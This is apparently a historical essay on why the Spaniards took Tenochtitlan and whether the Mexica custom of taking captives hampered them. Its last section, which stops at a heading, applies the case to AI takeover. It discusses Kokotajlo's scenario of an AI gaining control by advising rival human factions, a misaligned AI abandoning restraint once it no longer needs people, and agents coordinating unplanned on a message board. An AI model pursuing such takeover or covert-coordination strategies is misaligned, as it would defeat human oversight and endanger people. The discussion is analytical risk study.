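Extra deaths on this scale have to be weighed against the reinforcements that kept arriving. In a 2007 HistoryNet article, Hassig estimates that later landings multiplied the number of Spaniards perhaps eightfold, and that about half survived. If he is counting from the roughly 250 left after the fighting with Tlaxcala, about 2,000 Spaniards took part and about 1,000 died. Another 68 deaths would have raised the death toll by about 7 per cent, and another 136 by about 14 per cent. Cortés had already recovered from the far heavier losses of summer 1520.

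Clendinnen could fairly reply that a simple count understates how much Spanish deaths mattered, especially in July 1521, when Cortés could not replace the men quickly. Spaniards led the attacks, and a gap that a dozen of them opened could let in hundreds of allies. This is a good reason to think that 136 more deaths would have slowed the siege, but it does not show that the siege would have failed, because by then the Spaniards no longer had to storm the city to win.

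### If the Mexica had killed Cortés

Cortés is the one person whose survival might have mattered more than the totals. He reports that on 30 June the captain of his guard, Antonio de Quiñones, told him that nobody else would get out without him. Cortés had held together an alliance of peoples who did not much like one another and a Spanish army full of rivals. That evening he and the royal treasurer, Julián de Alderete, were already blaming each other for the unfilled breach.

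Cortés's death might not have ended the war, though. He was wounded and handed command of all three divisions to Sandoval for the rest of the day. Sandoval and Alvarado had both led large forces for months. The Tlaxcalans and Texcocans had their own reasons to destroy Tenochtitlan, and they had done too much against the city to expect mercy if it recovered. The Mexica even told the Tlaxcalans in Alvarado's camp that Cortés was dead and showed them heads to prove it. The Tlaxcalans were terrified, but their people later came back.

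It is also doubtful that the attempt to take Cortés alive shows a specifically Mexica weakness. Any army would most like to capture the enemy commander. According to the letter that Fitch excerpts, when a brigantine caught up with Cuauhtémoc's canoe in August, the archers in the bow took aim. The people in the canoe signalled that their ruler was on board, so the Spaniards held their fire and jumped in to seize him. Unlike the Mexica, the Spaniards had their target surrounded and succeeded. If the canoe had got away, historians might now argue that a Spanish preference for live captives prolonged the war.

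Cortés's escapes are the best case for calling the taking of captives "possibly decisive", but that argument depends on one man's importance and on two moments. His escapes don't support the broader claim that frequent rescues of Spaniards changed the balance of the siege.

### Indigenous allies

Hassig credits the Spanish victory to the alliance with Tlaxcala. The war the Spaniards fought against Tlaxcala in September 1519, before the alliance, shows how much they needed it. It left Cortés with about 250 Spaniards, most of them wounded. By HistoryNet's figures, his porters could have carried only enough bolts, shot and powder for seven to twelve hours of hard fighting. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans could have finished the expedition without attacking again, by encircling it for a short time.

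The Spaniards' war with Tlaxcala is close to a test of the capture argument. The Tlaxcalans were Nahuas who, like the Mexica, took captives for sacrifice, and they faced the same Spanish swords, guns and horses. They still nearly destroyed the Spaniards, mostly with arrows, darts and slingstones. The expedition survived because Tlaxcala's leaders decided to stop fighting.

The Spaniards and Tlaxcalans were much more effective together than apart. In most Mesoamerican battles, the larger army won by extending its line past the enemy's flank. Breaking through the center was very hard because both armies had similar weapons. Spanish cannon, crossbows and guns could open gaps there, and the Tlaxcalans had enough men to exploit them. Sometimes they disguised a few Spaniards as Indigenous warriors and hid them in their formations until the Mexica had committed to an attack. By the end, according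 to Hassig, Spaniards made up no more than one per cent of the forces attacking Tenochtitlan.

The allies also did much of the work that let the Spaniards use their weapons. In a Nahua account of the siege excerpted in Fitch's *Spaniards Besiege Tenochtitlan with Brigantines* (2004), cannon knock down a wall and the allies then fill the canals with stones and adobe. Other towns around the lake changed sides during the siege and sent canoes. Díaz del Castillo writes that after the defeat of 30 June, a Texcocan lord he calls Suchel advised Cortés to stop attacking every day and starve the city instead. He adds that the Spaniards had also thought of this but were too impatient to do it.

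Spanish writers were reluctant to share the credit with their allies. When the allies returned in July, Cortés told them that he had never needed their help, although they had kept him alive for two years. Daniel also gives them a fairly modest role and notes that they sometimes got in the way on the narrow causeways. That was a real problem, but it also shows how large the allied force was.

### Close formations and cavalry

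Daniel thinks historians have paid too much attention to Mexica ideas about war and not enough to how the two armies fought. The Spaniards had learned from their wars in Italy to combine different kinds of troops in small units that supported one another. During the siege Cortés had nine companies of about fifty men, three to a division. The men stood shoulder to shoulder, and Díaz del Castillo often mentions the danger of leaving the ranks.

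Daniel thinks Mexica warriors stood further apart than Spanish soldiers did. He follows Hassig, who suggested gaps of about six feet because a man needed room to swing a macuahuitl. A tight Spanish company could therefore push into a Mexica line or at least hold its ground against one. Daniel calls cavalry the "arm of decision". In Europe, infantry with long pikes had made the cavalry charge much less effective, but no army in Mexico had trained to stand against one.

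This offers another explanation for many of the encounters that Clendinnen describes. If a Mexica warrior grabbed a Spaniard, the Spaniard beside him could strike the warrior. Men got free because they fought in groups, whether their attackers meant to capture or kill them. It also explains why the Mexica caught so many Spaniards on 30 June, when the formation had fallen apart.

But the evidence for the gaps is thin. Hassig inferred the gaps from the weapon, while Díaz del Castillo, who faced these warriors, described them charging in closed ranks. Daniel also says the fate of the Mexica was decided on the open battlefield, especially at Otumba. That victory saved the Spaniards, but it did not give them the means to take an island city. In the earlier war in Tlaxcala, discipline and horses had also kept a small force alive for a while without winning anything.

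Daniel mentions the Mexica's supposed obsession with prisoners only as one of the older explanations, and he does not test it in detail. He does reject the idea behind it, that the Mexica had a fundamentally different conception of war, mainly because of Isaac's work on their bloody campaigns. His own theory doesn't require him to reject it, since Mexica warriors could have fought in a looser formation and also strongly wanted captives.

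### Armour and ships

Spanish armour helps explain why so many men survived to fight again. Hassig reports that one battle in Tlaxcala left one Spaniard dead and sixty wounded. Díaz del Castillo mentions one attack during the siege that wounded fifteen men, two of whom died, and another that killed four and wounded more than thirty. Far more Spaniards seem to have survived because an arrow or stone failed to kill them than because a warrior tried to capture them.

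Few Spaniards could afford full plate, and many wore a mixture of metal, mail and leather. This left the face and neck exposed but protected the torso, where a wound was most likely to be fatal. The Mexica and Tlaxcalans used quilted cotton, which was good enough that many Spaniards adopted it.

The brigantines mattered even more once the siege began. Cortés had more than 250 men on board them and only 200 Spanish infantry in his camp on the causeway, according to the letter in Fitch's *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan* (2004). The ships protected the causeways and hunted the canoes that brought in food and water. For a time the Mexica held them off with stakes in the lakebed. After 30 June the crews learned to break through the stakes by rowing hard with a good wind, and the Spaniards controlled the lake.

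The Mexica had no comparable way to keep the city supplied. More than 45 days into the siege, Cortés told the defenders that they could no longer get maize, meat, fruit or water from anywhere, according to the American Historical Association's *Cortes Tries to Take Tenochtitlan*. Although he complained that they were fighting harder than ever, without food they could only delay their defeat.

### Smallpox and hunger

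Smallpox had killed Cuitláhuac months before the siege. *Chapter 11 Siege of Tenochtitlan* (2009), another web copy from *The Broken Spears*, suggests the Mexica may have chosen him as ruler because he had warned Moctezuma not to let the strangers in. The epidemic must also have killed many warriors, though nobody recorded how many.

The epidemic struck both sides. Maxixcatl died of it in Tlaxcala, presumably along with many of the men who would have fought in 1521. The Spaniards mostly escaped, since many of them would have had the disease as children. The epidemic therefore made the Spaniards relatively stronger, and it gave Cortés a chance to influence the choice of new rulers in some allied towns. It is less clear that the epidemic changed the balance between the Mexica and their Nahua enemies.

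Hunger and bad water affected only the besieged. The chapter that describes the sacrifice of the 53 Spaniards goes on to describe the famine. In Lockhart's translation, people ate lizards, swallows, maize straw, salt grass, leather and even ground-up adobe. The water was salty, and many people who drank it died of dysentery. This was happening around the time of the greatest Mexica success. Killing a few dozen more Spaniards would not have reopened the lake, though a longer halt in the siege might have let some food through.

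### "Hampered" or "discarded"

Martin reports that Restall conceded in 2003 that taking captives hampered the Mexica. This is a much weaker claim than Clendinnen's, because a practice can hamper an army that still loses for other reasons.

Martin thinks the idea "should be discarded". He points out that it has usually been combined with claims about Moctezuma's weakness, Mexica fatalism and Spanish technical superiority, and that historians have since discredited most of these claims. Like Hassig, he considers Indigenous allies the main cause of the victory, and he stresses that they supplied food, medicine, labour and information as well as soldiers. He also relies on Restall's later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), which attributes the empire's fall to the breakdown of its political alliances.

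These are good arguments against making capture a main cause, but weaker ones for discarding it altogether, because an idea can be right even if it has been associated with bad ones. Martin's discussion of the war does not cover Cortés's two escapes or the men whom the canoes picked up on 30 June. Those episodes show that many Mexica warriors still wanted to take Spaniards alive after more than a year of fighting them. According to Clendinnen, Cuauhtémoc sent out a champion dressed as the Quetzal Owl in the last days to test whether the city could still win, and even he was believed to have taken three captives before he disappeared.

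Restall's word "hampered" fits this evidence better than Martin's verdict or Clendinnen's. The preference for captives probably saved some Spaniards, perhaps including Cortés, and may have made their siege a little easier. But the Mexica killed many Spaniards when they had the chance, and on any plausible count, too few escaped for their survival to have mattered as much as the vast allied army and the blockade that was starving the city.

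## What would make this a cultural advantage

The last premise of the capture argument is that the Spaniards' gain from the Mexica preference for captives was a cultural advantage, not one of tools, numbers, resistance to disease or the ability to reason. This is hard to show because the same event can have any of these causes. If a Mexica warrior grabs a Spaniard and the Spaniard breaks free, this supports the argument only if it happened because the warrior wanted a captive. The warrior may instead have had no weapon that could pierce a steel helmet, been too weak from hunger to hold on, or not understood what kind of enemy he was fighting.

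### Telling the causes apart

In the sixteenth century, the French essayist Michel de Montaigne tried to separate the causes of the Spanish victory. As the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov recounts in *The Morality of Conquest*, Montaigne imagined the war without the Spaniards' tricks, metal and guns, and without their opponents' shock at seeing bearded strangers on horses. He concluded that the Spaniards would have had no chance of winning.

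Todorov objects that nobody can remove a society's traits one at a time. He thinks the Spaniards' guns, metalworking and quicker psychological adjustment to strangers all grew out of the way they lived. He prefers the explanation of Montesquieu, who wrote in the eighteenth century that despotism and superstition had doomed Mexico. Montesquieu claimed that if a Descartes had arrived a hundred years before Cortés and taught the Mexicans that nature follows laws of motion, Cortés could never have destroyed the empire with a handful of men.

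Todorov is right about where guns come from, but the war separated some of these traits. The Tlaxcalans gained the help of Spanish horses and cannon through an alliance, and the Mexica fought with captured Spanish swords, without either people first adopting Spanish culture. Montesquieu's examples are also weak. He thought the Mexicans lost heart at the sight of horses, whereas Daniel finds that the fear wore off once people learned that horses could die. Montesquieu also thought the Mexica would have destroyed the Spaniards if they had respected the captive Moctezuma only as a man, but they attacked while the Spaniards still held him.

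So it is reasonable to ask what each cause would look like if it had mattered.

| Source of advantage | What we would expect to see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Custom of taking captives | Warriors spare men they could have killed, and armies without the custom do better with the same weapons | Cortés's escapes fit, but no Nahua army without the custom took part |
| Tools | The advantage changes with the ground and the supplies | Horses dominated open country but did little on the causeways |
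| Numbers | The war turns when allies join or leave | The siege was in danger when many allies went home in July 1521 |
| Disease | The advantage starts in autumn 1520 and is smaller against peoples who also fall ill | Smallpox killed the Mexica ruler, but also leaders and warriors among Cortés's allies |
| Reasoning ability | One side keeps failing to understand new problems, including those unrelated to captives | The Mexica soon found answers to horses, guns and ships, though not always good enough ones |

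The Mexica had the same custom in June 1520, when they drove the Spaniards out, and in August 1521, when they lost the city, so the custom alone cannot explain the different outcomes. Between those dates, Cortés gained ships, reinforcements and many more allies, and smallpox arrived. The custom could have hurt the Mexica more once their enemies were stronger, but then that new strength explains most of the difference.

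Some of the causes are connected, since the number of allies was partly a result of Spanish technology. In *Burying the White Gods*, Townsend argues that this technology kept the allies loyal, because they saw that their towns could not survive mounted raids and that ships would keep bringing more Spaniards. She doubts that the allies who left in July 1521 came back only because a prophecy had failed. In his letter, Cortés reports that a ship had brought powder and crossbows, and in the next sentence that the surrounding lands had come over to him. The order of these sentences does not prove that one event caused the other, and the failed prophecy could also have mattered.

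### From custom to intellect

Todorov was one of the writers who partly blamed the Mexica defeat on capture, but his better-known explanation, in *The Conquest of America* (1982), is about communication. In the Spanish edition, *La conquista de América* (Todorov, 2024), he calls himself more of a moralist than a historian and says the present matters more to him than the past.

*Una sinopsis de La conquista de América* (Castany Prado, 2021) summarizes Todorov's theory. Todorov thinks the Spaniards were better at communicating with other people, while the Mexica put more effort into communicating with the world, including nature and the gods. In his account, the Mexica believed the world was so orderly that any unusual event must foretell another, so when they were in trouble they asked how to know rather than what to do, as a Spaniard would. Moctezuma therefore had excellent reports from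 his spies but took them to diviners, who had the wrong expertise to interpret them. The Mexica could not place the Spaniards among the kinds of foreigners they knew, so they took them for gods. They gave up this belief fairly soon, but in Todorov's view the delay had already lost them the war.

Todorov denied that the Mexica were naturally inferior, and pointed out that they learned Spanish faster than the Spaniards learned their language. But he also called them "inadequate in a situation requiring improvisation", and he treated writing as a sign of how far a people's mental structures had evolved. On his account, the Incas, who kept records on knotted cords, believed most firmly that the Spaniards were gods. The Mexica, whose script was more developed, believed it for a while, and the Maya, whose script was the most developed, never did. This is a claim about what sort of thinking people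 were capable of, rather than about their customs.

Three cases are far too few to support such a theory, especially when much of the evidence for what people believed dates from after the conquest. Todorov also finds the same habit of mind in Columbus, who collected biblical prophecies of his own voyages. It did not stop Columbus from opening a continent to conquest, so it cannot be a very serious obstacle to action.

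Historians can easily make a similar shift from custom to intellect when they explain capture. A historian who thinks the Mexica kept trying to take Spaniards alive has to say why they did not stop. They may have wanted captives enough to accept the risk, or found it hard to change the rules of promotion during a war. Both explanations are about custom. But if the historian says instead that the Mexica could not see that they faced a new kind of enemy, that is a claim about what they could understand, and evidence that they valued captives does not support it.

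### Townsend's reply

Townsend's article is partly an answer to Todorov. She finds little evidence that the Mexica seriously believed the Spaniards were gods. Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for one. The story that people expected the god Quetzalcoatl to return from the east, and mistook Cortés for him, first appeared in full in the Florentine Codex, decades after the war. Sahagún's assistants on the codex came from families of priests and nobles, whom people might have blamed for failing to foresee the invasion. A story full of omens made it seem that their elders had known what was coming.

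She also follows the historian James Lockhart in dividing the codex's account of the war at the Toxcatl massacre. The part before the massacre reads like a fable, and the part after it like a military record. This makes sense if the informants had fought in the later battles as young men but had never heard Moctezuma talk to his advisers. The portrayal of Moctezuma as terrified and passive comes from the earlier, less reliable part.

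The Nahuas did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which Spanish writers translated as "god". But the word could also mean a demon, or a person who played the part of a god in a ceremony. Díaz del Castillo says that Cortés, to reinforce the Spaniards' reputation, sent some allies an old musketeer named Heredia, who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye, and let them present him to other towns as a *teotl* who would kill their enemies. Choosing Heredia makes little sense if the word meant only a glorious being. Townsend thinks people saw the Spaniards as strange sorcerers who owed allegiance to nobody.

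She mainly argues that one people can have better tools than another without being more intelligent. She follows Jared Diamond, who traced the gap in technology to farming. Some parts of Eurasia had protein-rich wild plants that made it worthwhile to settle down early, whereas people in Mexico needed thousands of years to turn a nearly useless wild grass into good maize. That left them less time to develop things like steel.

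The two sides also had very different amounts of information. The German artist Albrecht Dürer saw Mexican treasures on display in Brussels in July 1520, more than a year before Tenochtitlan fell. Educated Europeans had been reading printed reports on the Americas since 1511. Moctezuma had kept a watch on the coast since 1517. He asked experts from across his empire to search their books and traditions, but almost none could tell him anything about the strangers. One man correctly warned him that the first ships had come only to find the way and that others would follow.

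This answers Todorov's question, in his essay on Montaigne, of why the Spaniards were not equally stunned by people so unlike themselves. They had been in the Caribbean for a generation and had come to Mexico to look for such people. Information is also a better explanation than a difference in thinking, because it predicts that the Mexica would do better as they learned more. By the siege they had a clear idea of what the Spaniards could and could not do. Cortés hoped that a catapult he had built would terrify them into surrender, but in the Nahua account its stone drops almost straight down, and the Spaniards argue and jab their fingers at one another.

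Townsend is less convincing on capture itself. She cites Clendinnen for the claim that Mexica warriors did not want Spaniards for sacrifice, which is hard to reconcile with the formal killing of a large group of them after the defeat of 30 June. She also thinks Europeans were bound to conquer the Mexica eventually, even if Cortés had failed, which is plausible given how many ships followed him. But if she is right, the Mexica would have lost whether or not they took captives, so their defeat is not evidence that the custom harmed them.

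### The Tlaxcalans wanted captives too

Another difficulty for the capture argument is that the Tlaxcalans, the Mexica's most important enemy, also took prisoners for sacrifice, and they won the war. Martin notes that general histories usually describe captive-taking as common among Aztec peoples, not peculiar to the Mexica. A custom that the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans shared cannot explain why one lost and the other won.

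Among Nahua fighters, the effects of trying to take captives should roughly have cancelled out, since Mexica and Tlaxcalan warriors ran the same risk of letting an opponent escape. Any advantage would therefore have come mainly from the small share of fights in which a Mexica warrior faced a Spaniard.

A defender of the argument can reply that only the Spaniards needed to fight differently, because they led the attacks and each mattered far more than their numbers suggest. Todorov, in Castany Prado's summary, describes units of ten Spanish horsemen and ten thousand Indigenous foot soldiers. If one horseman escaped because an enemy tried to take him alive, Cortés kept a tenth of that unit's cavalry. This is the best version of the argument, and Daniel gives it some support, since he considers Spanish infantry and cavalry the decisive difference between the armies.

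Daniel's reasons, close formations and cavalry, have nothing to do with wanting to kill. Both would have worked just as well if every Spaniard had been hoping to take a prisoner for ransom. So the reply explains why letting a Spaniard escape harmed the Mexica, but not why Spaniards were so effective.

Daniel's account suggests that fighting in close order is a better candidate for a cultural advantage, since it is as much a learned custom as taking captives. The Spaniards owed much of it to Gonzalo Fernández de Córdoba, a general in the Italian wars who had taught different kinds of infantry to rely on one another. If Daniel is right that the Mexica fought further apart, the Spaniards' advantage came from drill as well as steel, because men with the same swords and shields could have fought badly without it.

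The Mexica had sensible reasons not to adopt closed formations. In a passage Daniel quotes, Hassig explains that the Mexica would have had to retrain their professional warriors, which would have taken a long time. Closed formations were the usual defense against cavalry, but they would also have given Spanish gunners an easier target, and the Mexica faced cavalry and guns at once.

### What the Mexica changed and what they kept

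The Mexica changed much else about how they fought. They put stakes in the lakebed to stop the brigantines and fitted their war canoes with armour against crossbows and guns. They mounted captured Spanish swords on poles and used them as pikes against horsemen. Townsend adds that canoe crews learned to zigzag so fast that gunners could not aim at them. Before the siege, the Mexica secretly opened a dike to try to trap a Spanish force on an island with only one causeway to the shore. They also captured a cannon but had neither the powder nor the training to fire it, so they sank it in the lake, where the Spaniards could not get it back.

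Most of these responses were static, as Hassig points out, and a pit or a row of stakes works only if the enemy comes to it. Still, they are strong evidence against Todorov's claim that the Mexica could not improvise. The Mexica had to learn how unfamiliar weapons worked, find their weaknesses and organise many people to exploit them, often within months.

Martin goes further and thinks these measures show that the Mexica saw war as a series of technical and tactical problems for the whole army, rather than a set of contests between men who wanted captives. This fairly describes their commanders, but it does not follow that individual warriors had stopped wanting captives. At Xochimilco, according to Daniel, massed warriors with improvised pikes stopped a cavalry charge near a bridge. In the same fight they pulled Cortés off his horse and, it seems, still tried to take him alive, despite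 having adopted a new weapon.

One of several reasons this custom might have lasted when others changed is that abandoning it would have helped the city but hurt the individual warrior. A row of stakes protected everyone in the city without hurting any warrior's chance of promotion. Killing a Spaniard at once also helped everyone, but the man who did it gave up a captive who could have earned him a higher rank. If he alone decided to kill, he lost a lot and the city gained very little. Only the ruler could have solved this, by rewarding warriors as generously for killing Spaniards as for capturing them.

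The harm was also harder to see. Everyone could see the stakes fail when a brigantine broke through them, but a Spaniard's escape from a warrior's grip looked like bad luck, and nobody could count how many more of the enemy might have died if warriors had fought differently. On 30 June the custom even seemed to work very well, since the sight of the prisoners' deaths frightened the Spaniards and many of their allies went home.

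The Mexica also had a religious reason to keep taking captives for sacrifice. If they believed that victory depended on feeding the gods, a desperate siege was the worst time to stop. Acting on that belief was not bad reasoning, even if the belief was false.

The Mexica could have changed the custom by order, since an earlier army on the Gulf slopes had obeyed a command to take no prisoners. The accounts of the siege described here mention no such command from Cuauhtémoc. He may never have thought of it, or he may have doubted that his men would obey. He may also have judged the disadvantage too small to bother with, which would have been reasonable, since few Spaniards seem to have escaped because of the custom.

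### The Pequot War and what came after

The later effects are easier to follow in a comparable case from New England. In 1637 English colonists went to war with the Pequots of what is now Connecticut. On 26 May, English soldiers with Mohegan and Narragansett allies surrounded a fortified Pequot village at Mystic. The English set it on fire and shot or cut down people who tried to escape. Several hundred died, many of them women and children. John Underhill, one of the English captains, wrote that the allies admired how the English fought but complained that it was "too furious, and slays too many men".

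The Narragansetts had practical as well as moral reasons to object. Many Native peoples in the region adopted captives into families that had lost members, so a massacre destroyed part of what they hoped to gain. Much like the Tlaxcalans, the Narragansetts shared some of their enemy's limits on war and were on the winning side because they had joined people who did not share those limits.

Adam Hirsch's *The Collision of Military Cultures in Seventeenth-Century New England* (1988) and Patrick Malone's *The Skulking Way of War* (1991) trace how Native warfare changed in the following decades. Warriors took up guns and often became better shots than the colonists. They also became readier to burn settlements and to kill people whom they might once have spared. Lee's *Peace Chiefs and Blood Revenge* studies patterns of restraint in Native American warfare from 1500 to 1800. Native peoples had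 fought lethal wars before the attack on Mystic in 1637, and they kept some of their limits on violence afterwards.

The colonists faced the results in King Philip's War of 1675 and 1676, named for Metacom, a Wampanoag leader whom the English called King Philip. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Importance of Early American Military History* (2008), the fighting came within eight miles of Boston and pushed the frontier back almost to where it had been in the 1640s. The war killed more people, relative to the population, than any other in American history.

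Any advantage the English had gained from ignoring local limits had therefore shrunk a great deal within 38 years. It may have shrunk sooner, but New England had no war of similar size in between that would show this. The effect of new customs also can't be separated from that of guns, because Native warriors acquired both in the same period. The English still won, but Chet argues in *Starting Over* that they mostly fought in conventional European ways, were usually ineffective in attack, and often won by relying on defence. If so, their later success did not depend on being more ruthless than their enemies.

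The Pequots had little chance to learn from Mystic, because the massacre and the pursuit that followed broke their power, and the victors divided up many of the survivors. The lesson was useful mostly to other peoples. The Mexica were more fortunate at first, because the massacre at Toxcatl left them strong enough to drive the Spaniards out within weeks, and they then had almost a year to prepare for the siege. The advantage of breaking a shared limit seems to last only until the other side stops expecting people to respect it, but a severe enough first blow can decide a war before then.

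Unlike surprise, which wears off as people learn, the Mexica preference for captives did not depend on a false belief about the Spaniards. A warrior could know that a Spaniard would kill him and still want to bring the man home alive. A restraint of this kind can last as long as people have their own reasons to keep it.

Learning what an enemy is willing to do is also not enough to stop him. The Narragansetts had known since 1637 how the English could fight. In December 1675 an English army, with Mohegan and Pequot allies, attacked their fortified village in a Rhode Island swamp, set it on fire and killed several hundred people.

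## AI as an adversary without human restraint

Several writers on AI risk use the fall of Tenochtitlan to argue that an AI could defeat people who seem much stronger. The two best-known comparisons make broader claims about technology, diplomacy and surprise, and do not use the capture argument. A closer parallel would be people losing to an AI because they fight and bargain by rules that it has no reason to follow.

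### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

The most detailed comparison is AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), a post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He responds to the view that an AI starting out in a laboratory with few resources could take over only with almost godlike technology. He compares Cortés with Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

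Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He suggests they would have lacked the conquerors' "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which came from experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, for example, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The conquerors knew when they could break a promise and which outrages people would tolerate, while their opponents often misjudged them.

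These skills could count as a cultural advantage, since people learn them, but they have nothing to do with taking captives. Kokotajlo came closer to the capture argument after reading Prescott's history, when he listed several Mexica mistakes. One was not telling their troops to kill the Spaniards instead of capturing them for sacrifice. His argument about AI does not depend on that mistake.

In his short talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. A would-be ruler persuades some people to obey him, wins a battle with their help, and gains more allies for the next one. An AI might similarly advise one human faction against another and end up in charge of both. The diplomatic account fits the Spanish–Mexica War fairly well. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés began the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between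 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies.

Those figures also make the war a less striking example of a small force defeating a large one. Tlaxcala's council had chosen to spare the expedition, and although Cortés used the alliance skilfully, he did not create the hatred behind it. An AI that tried to win as he did would need people who expected to gain from its victory. It might find them easily, but its success would depend on conflicts among humans as well as its own abilities.

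Readers of the post also objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo replied that it played no part in Albuquerque's success, that Cortés had got far before smallpox arrived, and that the epidemic struck his allies too. These are good answers to the claim that disease explains everything, but they don't show how Cortés would have done against a healthy Tenochtitlan under Cuitláhuac, who was preparing for all-out war when smallpox killed him.

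One reader of the talk nearly drew the parallel about norms. Citing Jared Diamond, the reader suggested that the conquerors succeeded by doing things outside their opponents' frame of reference, such as inviting an emperor to talk and then kidnapping him. Another reader answered that the Inca understood deception and that European kings had also walked into ambushes, and preferred Kokotajlo's explanation that the Spaniards had more experience of first contact. That seems right for Mexico too. Armies there used feints and ambushes long before Cortés came, but Moctezuma did not know what these particular strangers would do.

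### Yudkowsky and Soares on guns

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions the Aztecs to make a point about unfamiliar technology, not about captives or restraint. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, they predict that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would attack with technology its victims had not thought possible, and they compare this to "the Aztecs facing down guns".

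Guns are a poor example, because the Spaniards had few of them and mostly fought with swords. Horses or brigantines would have been better examples, since both were new to the Mexica and did far more damage to them. But changing the example would not change the prediction about superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), AI developers who reject the book's conclusion, complain that it offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. This is a fair criticism of the Aztec line if anyone treats it as evidence, but the line does little harm as an illustration.

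The book's account of how AI acquires goals is more relevant to restraint. As Lawfare summarises it, training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, and developers will struggle to control what it wants. Such an AI might ignore human limits on violence without hating anyone, simply because those limits did not help it get what it wanted.

### The parallel in four premises

The parallel concerns misaligned AI and norms of restraint. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Norms of restraint are shared rules that limit whom one may attack, by what means, or how far one may press a victory. None of the writers above sets out the whole argument, which would need four premises.

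1. People hold back in war largely because of reciprocity, surrender and bargaining. They spare prisoners so that the enemy will spare theirs, accept surrender because living people are useful, and make agreements because fighting is expensive.
2. A misaligned AI may not need any of these things.
3. People would still expect it to behave as though it did.
4. They would discover their mistake too late to adapt.

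The Mexica preference for captives is an awkward model for the restraint an AI adversary might lack. It mainly competed with the aim of killing the enemy quickly. Warriors who took men alive for priests to kill were not showing mercy, and the custom did not limit how far the Mexica could press a victory. The closer precedents in Mexico are cases in which people trusted an opponent to observe a limit, as the Mexica did when they danced unarmed at the festival of Toxcatl while Spanish soldiers were in the city.

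### Why people hold back

Mexican history supports much of the first premise. In the early flower war with Chalco, nobles on each side released the nobles they caught, but stopped doing so once the two sides began fighting in anger. The Mexica and Cortés both spared towns that submitted, because they wanted subjects who could work and pay tribute.

Moral argument, as well as self-interest, was a source of restraint among the Spaniards. *Responding to the Requerimiento* quotes a sermon of 1511 in which the friar Antonio de Montesinos asked by what right the colonists of Hispaniola enslaved the Taíno and made war on them. His sermon did not protect the Mexica ten years later. Still, the Spaniards had norms, so an AI with none would be a stranger kind of enemy than Cortés was.

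*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, which begins with the Aztecs, gives a better example of changing norms by comparing British settlement in Australia and New Zealand. The British treated Australia as nobody's land. About fifty years later they signed the Treaty of Waitangi with many Māori chiefs, which preserved some Māori land rights, although the English and Māori texts differed on how much power the chiefs gave up. By then a humanitarian movement had grown in Britain, and the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment. The Māori also had guns, strong forts and chiefs with whom the British could negotiate. Because the British had both moral and practical reasons to make a treaty, we cannot tell from this case how much protection conscience alone would have given the Māori.

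People can also fight with very little restraint. In the Second World War, Germany let about three million Soviet prisoners die, and the Allies burned whole cities. Nuclear-armed states still prepare to kill millions of civilians if deterrence fails. Modern governments know what an enemy who ignores the usual limits can do. An AI enemy would be new in lacking the interests that often make even brutal states stop. Germany, for instance, tried to keep more Soviet prisoners alive once it needed their labour.

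### What an AI would need from people

Cortés depended on people to feed his men, carry their supplies and do most of the fighting, and after the war the Spaniards needed workers. At present an AI also depends on people, to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. A misaligned AI that killed these people would soon stop running unless it had machines to do their work.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the AI rules through people who obey it. Such an AI would have much the same reasons as Cortés had to accept surrender and keep its promises to useful allies. The second premise is therefore most plausible at a later stage, when the AI no longer needs human labour or consent. Its earlier restraint would then be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

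The Tlaxcalans' alliance with Spain gives some idea of the risk. *Some random thoughts* notes that it won them benefits, including tribute exemptions and the right to bear arms. Kokotajlo points out that the Spaniards later broke their treaties with Indigenous allies and took control of the whole region. Both claims are true. A bargain with a stronger party can be worth having and still lose much of its value once that party can get what it wants in other ways.

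Even an AI with no moral objection to killing might find restraint useful, because people surrender more readily to an enemy who spares them. The Toxcatl massacre set off a rising against the Spaniards, and Mexica distrust of Spanish promises later prolonged the siege. An AI could ignore the advantage of restraint only if it were so strong that human resistance hardly mattered.

An AI adversary might also bargain with other AIs and leave people out. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an incident in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, used a German message board to communicate while retrieving information from the web. They left about 18,000 posts and identified themselves as coming from OpenAI. The agents were discussing a task, not forming an alliance, but the incident suggests that agents can find ways to cooperate that nobody planned.

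The second premise also requires that the AI has not come to care about human norms. Today's language models learn from human writing, which contains treaties and sermons against cruelty as well as admiring accounts of massacres. Developers then train them further on stated principles. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. The document explains why the models should behave in certain ways and sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. These models are therefore much less foreign to people than the Spaniards were to the Mexica. But an AI could know human norms without following them, just as Cortés knew the Spanish law of conquest well enough to bring a notary but did not always follow it.

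*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) describes an earlier study in which Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating a cooperative partner but both do badly if both cheat. In nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that cheated. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when hostile opponents exploited them, while Claude was more flexible. The models therefore differed in how they reciprocated. The game also rewards sustained cooperation, whereas an AI that could win outright might have no incentive to cooperate.

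### Simulated nuclear crises

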